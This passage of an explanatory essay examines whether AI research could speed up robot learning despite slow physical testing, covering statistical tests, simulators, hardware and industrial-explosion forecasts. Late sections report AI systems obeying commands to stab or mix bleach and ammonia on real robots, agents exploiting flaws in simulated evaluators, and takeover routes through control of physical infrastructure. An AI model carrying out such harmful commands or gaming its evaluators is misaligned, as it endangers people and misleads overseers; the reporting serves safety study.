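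The 40% figure is an illustration, and the true share must vary widely. A team that trains a walking policy in simulation may need the robot for a small part of the project. If that part were 10%, the limit would be a tenfold speedup. The law also covers only how quickly research cycles follow one another. Choosing better experiments could make each cycle achieve more, which would speed up progress even if cycles stayed at four weeks.

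More importantly, the calculation assumes that AI cannot shorten the tests. Inference Magazine acknowledges that automated researchers could ease the problem by designing better simulations. Teams can also run more robots at once or get more information from each trial.

### More robots and fewer trials

The trials in a comparison of two finished policies do not depend on one another, so 29 robots could do 29 hours of testing in one hour. With enough robots, the limit becomes money and labour instead of time. ENPIRE's eight robots were only a little over twice as fast as one, but its agents had to learn from each experiment before choosing the next. Comparing finished policies does not require this, so adding robots should speed it up more.

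Labour is the harder part to scale. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that few real tests can run in parallel, and that people often have to record the results and reset the scene by hand. They mention AutoEval, which uses trained models to do both jobs. ENPIRE's agents also wrote their own scoring and reset programs, so automated research could remove much of this labour, at least for tasks that a robot can undo. These include inserting a pin into a hole, but not cutting a zip tie.

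Better statistics also help. In an ordinary test, the team has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because checking the result repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test that a team can check after every pair of trials and stop early. Snyder and colleagues' version also works with partial credit. It keeps a running number X, which starts at 1, and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

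1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and declare the new policy better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, X would get there after eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded, provided the old policy never won a pair.

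On data that included more than 4,500 real rollouts, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. At best, that would cut the 29-hour comparison to about nine hours. Some of the saving came from partial credit, which distinguishes a policy that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves, whereas a pass-or-fail test scores both zero. Early stopping cannot shorten a successful 3,000-trial reliability test, because the team needs every trial to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

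### Choosing policies in simulation

Researchers could reduce physical testing the most by testing most policies in a simulator and only the best few on robots. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Contact-Anchored Policies* to develop policies that pick up objects and open and close doors and drawers. Their simulator, EgoGym, sacrifices realistic images for speed and variety, with 915 objects to pick up. It is fast enough to test policies repeatedly during training, which is useful because the usual measure of progress, prediction error on held-back demonstrations, is a poor guide to success on a robot.

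To check the simulator, the researchers sent four versions of the picking policy to an evaluator who did not know the simulated scores. The results of 5,000 simulated episodes agreed well with those of 250 real trials. The simulator also helped explain failures. One version often gripped an object without lifting it far enough, which led the researchers to notice that many demonstrations contained moments after the grasp when the hand barely moved. They removed those moments, and the next version did better in simulation and on the robot. An AI agent could do this kind of work between real tests.

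Other simulators vary widely in accuracy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three of them, using five policies, 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. It measured the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 when the rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. World models can also serve as simulators, an approach that *PlayWorld* (2026) and *ProWorld* (2026) tested. *MANIGUARD* (2026) used a physics simulator to predict both success and safety violations, such as knocking over an object.

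| Project | What it predicted | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| *A Practical Recipe*, SIMPLER simulator | Success of five policies | 0.40 |
| The same, VLA-Arena simulator | Success of five policies | 0.73 |
| The same, REALM simulator | Success of five policies | 0.79 |
| *PlayWorld* | Success, with 20 real trials per policy | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Success of three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
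| *MANIGUARD* | Success of three policies, 360 real trials | 0.91 |
| The same | Safety violations in the same trials | 0.09 |

Some of the disagreement between simulated and real results comes from noise in the real tests. In the comparison of three simulators, each policy had only five real rollouts per task under each kind of change, such as new lighting or a new object. That makes 45 rollouts per kind of change across the nine tasks, so the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Still, the policy that performed best on the real robot under visual changes ranked fourth of five in one simulator.

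Briefly training the policies on demonstrations from REALM raised the correlation between its simulated results and real ones from 0.79 to 0.88. The benefit peaked at ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the simulated tests were worse than before the training at predicting which changes would hurt the policies most, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), one of the larger checks of a world model, compared a video generator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The model ranked the versions accurately and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than new backgrounds or clutter. It also let the researchers look for dangerous behaviour without risking an accident. In one generated video, the robot touched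 a person's hand while reaching for a block, and it made the same mistake in a real test with props.

### Where the predictions fail

The Veo model predicted success rates that were too low, whereas *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports predictions that were slightly too high. A team therefore cannot apply the same correction to every world model and has to measure each one's bias on a robot.

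Inflated scores often come from errors in predicting contact. A world model may show a cup rising with the gripper after a grasp that would have missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports this error in its baseline predictions, especially where the policies rarely succeeded. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, although this was measured against a physics simulator, not real robots. The Veo model also had trouble with small objects, and once made a new object appear while the gripper was handling another.

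Longer tasks are also harder to simulate. The Veo tests lasted eight seconds each, which is long enough to pick up a banana but not to fold a shirt. Ma and colleagues chained 324,000 short segments of world-model video into episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and small errors accumulated until they could change how a policy was judged. High scores for video quality did not guarantee accuracy either. A model that produced a completely still picture scored well on some standard measures, though it did not respond to any action.

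Saving computing power can also reverse a test result. A video model makes its pictures by refining random noise in several steps, and using fewer steps takes less computation. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five world models. With only two steps, the policy Octo ranked above OpenVLA in some of the models, the opposite of their order on real robots.

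The safety result in *MANIGUARD* is more worrying for anyone who wants to use robots near people. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real robot, so the simulator revealed a real fault. But it gave no useful information about how often such faults would happen on the real robot. The comparison is imperfect because software judged the simulated trials and a person judged the real ones, but a team still could not have used the simulated violation rate to decide whether the robot was safe enough.

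Automated research would make these evaluators harder to rely on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may inaccurately score a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. An agent that tries thousands of changes and keeps the highest-scoring ones is likely to find such flaws, much as reinforcement learning does.

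### How much robot time simulation saves

High correlations can give a false impression of how well a simulator would choose between similar policies. *PlayWorld*, for example, deliberately tested policies with a wide range of success rates. Suppose that real success rates vary with a standard deviation of 25 points and that the simulator's correlation is 0.9. Its typical error is then

25 × √(1/0.9² − 1) ≈ 12 points

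If an agent later has to choose among policies whose success rates vary by only 3 points, the same error reduces the correlation to

3 / √(3² + 12²) ≈ 0.24

This assumes that the errors are unrelated. Similar policies may share errors, and the simulator would then rank them better than this. The best evaluators are also more accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.41 points, and the only ranking error was a tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success. That would be accurate enough to reject a poor policy but not to distinguish 90% from 92%.

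Badithela and colleagues found a way to use an inaccurate simulator without trusting it. They run a policy in n real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then run it in N further simulated scenes. In the simplest version, the estimate of real success is

average simulated score in the N scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n scenes

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The method saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was about −0.05, the method saved no real trials, regardless of the number of simulations. These correlations are for one policy's scores across different scenes, which are harder to predict than the ranking of several policies.

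Simulation therefore saves much more time when a team is searching for a good policy than when it is measuring the final policy's performance. If a simulator let a team test only one idea in ten on robots, the four weeks of testing in the earlier example would shrink to less than half a week, and the limit on the speedup would rise from 2.5 to 25. That requires a simulator that rarely rejects good ideas and agents that don't send ten times as many ideas to the robots.

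The final reliability test would still need real trials, but a team would not have to repeat it after every change, and 100 robots could do 3,000 two-minute trials in an hour. For tasks that are quick and safe to repeat, physical testing looks more like a large expense than a barrier that would delay research for years. It is a more serious limit for slow tasks, rare accidents and anything a robot cannot reset.

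### New hands and motors

Software cannot remove a robot's physical limits. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 and the Shadow hand, which OpenAI used to solve a Rubik's cube, only 4. Electric motors are part of the problem because they produce little turning force for their weight, respond slowly and work poorly when small enough to fit in fingers.

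The essay describes projects to replace these parts, funded by the British government research agency ARIA. One group is developing a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle when current passes through it, but it still needs a very high voltage. Another is working on clutches that would let several joints share one gearbox. For touch, one group is building an electronic skin from a material whose conductivity changes with the force on it, and another detects contact through changes in a magnetic field.

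AI could help with much of this work by searching for materials, arranging the sensors on a fingertip and weighing their cost against the amount of wiring. But a model that predicts how a new material behaves needs measurements of that material. Inference Magazine also doubts that a simulation could show how well an artificial skin would survive a month of intense use, so someone still has to make the skin and test it until it wears out.

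Hardware tests are harder to speed up than policy tests because they have to happen in sequence. Suppose a new hand takes two months to make and one month to wear out. A team could then complete only four generations a year, even if AI designed each one instantly. Building 50 designs at once would let the team explore more options, but it would still have to finish four generations before testing a fifth. Faster manufacturing would help, and so would simulations good enough to skip a generation. Inference Magazine expects AI to reduce the number of rounds of testing without eliminating them.

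Better control of existing machines could achieve a lot in the meantime. A hand that carries 4 kilograms is strong enough for almost any shirt, plate or jar, and simple industrial grippers can lift far more. Generalist's pretraining results show how much a better policy can improve the same robot's performance on simple tasks. Inference Magazine accepts that making full use of current hardware would make some valuable tasks possible, but not everything that people do by hand. It does not estimate how much of that work would remain out of reach.

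Skilled operators could test what today's robot hardware can do by teleoperating it through a broad sample of manual jobs. The share they completed would be a lower bound on the share the hardware can do. Their failures would be harder to interpret, because an operator who cannot feel the gripper may drop a glass that a policy with access to the gripper's force sensors could hold.

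## Whether an AI research loop would stay confined to digital work

Because physical tests are slow, a loop of AI improving AI could run far ahead on computers while robots improved gradually. Someone who calls such a loop "confined to digital work" could mean any of three things:

- The loop needs no physical input. It keeps improving without new recordings, robot trials or other measurements of the physical world.
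- Its products can act only through computers. They write code and send messages, but they can't move anything.
- Physical competence arrives, but later. The AI systems learn manual work months or years after they outdo people at AI research.

An AI research loop could need no physical input and still produce a model that can move physical objects. If Huxiu is right that no one trained Astra specifically for robots, OpenAI has already made such a model, though people did much of the research. A loop could also depend on physical work and produce only digital skills. For example, AI systems that design better AI chips need factories to make and test them, but the models trained on those chips might only write software. Predictions that physical competence will come late still imply that AI will eventually develop it.

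Even an AI research loop that needs no robot data uses electricity and chips. The software intelligence explosion that Forethought describes would run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so it could continue for a while without new factories, but any large increase in computing power would require physical industry.

### Why physical automation might come later

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, argues that AI will automate cognitive tasks before physical ones because cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in AI research, and because documents and screen recordings already show how people do them. Cognitive tasks are also entirely virtual, so no physical parts can jam or break.

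Forethought also expects physical automation to move more slowly once it starts. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology has a doubling time of one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

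These reasons vary in strength. The guess for robot technology is wide enough to include robots improving faster than chips. The point about data has weakened since May 2025, because companies now have millions of hours of video of people at work, and general-purpose models can operate robot arms without demonstrations of the task. The point about copying still holds, since no software can make a robot as cheap to duplicate as a file.

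Forethought does not expect AI to wait for robots before it changes physical work. In the first stage of its industrial explosion, AI directs human workers. They wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI tells them what to do next and reorganises whole factories around what it observes. Forethought multiplies three guesses:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

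and rounds the result to a tenfold increase in physical output. The factor of 3 is the gap between top firms and average ones, and better machines may explain part of that gap, so good management might not close it. But even a doubling would be an enormous physical effect from systems that could not pick up a spanner. Physical competence can therefore come late without AI's effects being limited to computers.

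### Why an AI that can do remote work might soon run machines

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely would soon be able to operate machines. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require predicting how objects move and continuing to learn. Binder argues that a system with those skills could also learn to operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated by remote control. He concludes that the machines are good enough and have lacked only a cheap, competent controller.

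The argument resembles the one from teleoperation, whose weak point was that a clever AI might still be slow to learn new controls. Binder avoids this problem by defining the AI as able to do every remote job, which a slow learner could not. But the research loop would then have to produce an AI that can do thousands of jobs besides AI research. Forethought expects AI systems to emerge from a software intelligence explosion without data on how to do most of those jobs. It then allows months for gathering that data, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

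The best current models are very good at software and bad at housework. This doesn't settle whether Binder's claim is right, because none of them can do every remote job. Binder reports that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

Binder and Forethought disagree less than it seems, because the delay has two parts: an AI has to learn to control machines, and then someone has to build enough of them. Binder expects the learning to be quick, but in his model electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production takes a few years to reach tens of millions of units. He and Forethought both estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, since Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of its two methods.

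### What work a self-sustaining industrial economy needs

In a series on the industrial explosion, which he discussed with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, Binder asks what work an economy would need if it only had to build more of itself. He starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, and replaces the human workers with robots and chips. The result is an economy of construction, machinery and electrical equipment, with no need for waiters or lawyers. It would also have little need for laundries, so it could grow even if robots still couldn't fold shirts.

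He then uses O\*NET, a US database of what each job involves, to split the remaining occupations into activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it.

| What the work requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the economy would not need it), or only remote work | About 53% |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Reading an instrument, measuring a part or judging something by eye | 8% |
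| Movement and dexterity | 33% |

Factories account for half of the work in the last row, outdoor work such as construction for 32%, and installation, maintenance and repair for 18%. Binder considers factories the easiest to automate, because engineers can design the building and the flow of parts to suit the machines. Repair is the hardest, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

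The figures look more precise than they are. The activities come from O\*NET, but Binder sorted them into categories himself, based on what it would take to automate each one. He says a rigorous study of construction would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done one. His categories also assume that people will redesign workplaces. For example, he counts reading a gauge as perception because a sensor could replace the reader, but installing the sensor is manual work.

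Epoch AI used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify O\*NET tasks across US occupations, and found that people could do around 34% of them remotely. Binder's 53% is higher partly because it includes work that his economy would not need. The two results may therefore be compatible, but neither is based on observing people try to do the tasks remotely.

The size of the part that resists automation matters a great deal. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. More generally, if people must still do a share f of the work, production can grow by a factor of

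1/f

If people still do all the manual work, f is 0.33 and production could only triple. If they do only installation, maintenance and repair, f is 0.18 × 0.33 ≈ 0.06 and production could grow about 17-fold. Both figures assume that people can switch jobs easily, which is doubtful for moves such as from accounting to furnace repair.

Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of the work, even if an AI as capable as a person controlled them. He is least confident about routing floppy cables and about jobs that people do by feel, such as plugging in a connector they can't see. Simulators and video also capture these kinds of contact worst, so a loop that worked only on computers would probably have most trouble with them too.

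### A loop that hires people and rents robots

An AI research loop with money but no robots could order much of what it needs online. Robotics Center, a robotics supplier, leases robots, sells robot datasets, collects teleoperated recordings for customers and tests policies on real arms. The loop could also pay people to wear cameras at work.

An AI research loop for robot learning needs physical input, whoever owns the equipment. It can still act only through computers if it buys existing recordings, since no one has to move anything on its behalf. But if it rents a robot arm, its commands move real objects, just as they would if it owned the arm.

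Hiring people is harder to classify as digital or physical. The AI sends only messages and money, but a worker then does something physical at its request, such as tightening a bolt. Calling this digital work would be odd, because a command to a robot is also just a message. Hiring a worker still differs from commanding a robot in an important way, because the worker can refuse, ask what the job is for or report it to someone.

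Physical testing would still limit the pace of research if the loop rented its robots, since a leased arm runs no faster than any other. If all its suppliers stopped at once, the loop could probably keep improving at AI research because, as Forethought points out, its own daily work provides the real tasks it needs for that. But its robot policies would stop improving wherever the next step required a new measurement, such as how easily a wet glass slips from a particular gripper.

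### What physical competence adds to the danger

Keeping AI away from robots would not stop it from doing a great deal of harm. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking. A system that can only write can also explain to a person how to make a poison, or pay someone to do a dangerous job without saying what the job is for.

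Robots would make such a system less dependent on people. Power stations and chip factories need workers, who can strike or switch off the equipment. Forethought thinks that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. To do without people entirely, the system would need far more than one good robot-control policy, because its machines would have to run mines, factories and power supplies. Binder's estimates of how fast robots could multiply imply that building all this would take years.

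Binder worries more about the people who would control the machines. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some leverage, and full automation would weaken that leverage. Automation could also upset the balance of power between countries. If production doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI but win the one for industrial dominance. That is possible only if physical automation lags far enough behind human-level AI to leave time for a second race.

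Physical skill also determines whether a robot succeeds when someone gives it a harmful command. In September 2026, Robocurve ran a test called RoboHarm, in which three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots. Each system received five dangerous instructions, with 20 trials of each. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll, and another was to pour containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes the announcement by Robocurve's Jay Chooi, who wrote that Astra attempted the harmful action 97% of the time. Astra completed 60 of its 100 trials, while Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 80 and completed 34. MolmoAct2, a VLA that cannot refuse, completed only six because it controlled the robot poorly.

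RoboHarm measures obedience, not whether a model would seek out harm by itself, and its five instructions are a small sample. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Robocurve and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested seven models. They refused 73% of the harmful requests in text but only 19% when steering a simulated robot's grippers. Telling the models what the objects were did not make them refuse more often, so failure to recognize the objects can't be the main reason for the gap.

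*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested innocent instructions in hazardous scenes, such as putting down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box, and found a different pattern. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in simulated robot control, but the increase was confined to three models with public parameters. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase as a group. Astra's obedience in RoboHarm may therefore depend on the kind of task.

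A robot that lacks physical competence can also be dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in situations designed to bring out failures. The models had behaved well in written versions of the same situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model that understood its surroundings better should make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at carrying out a harmful instruction that it did not refuse.
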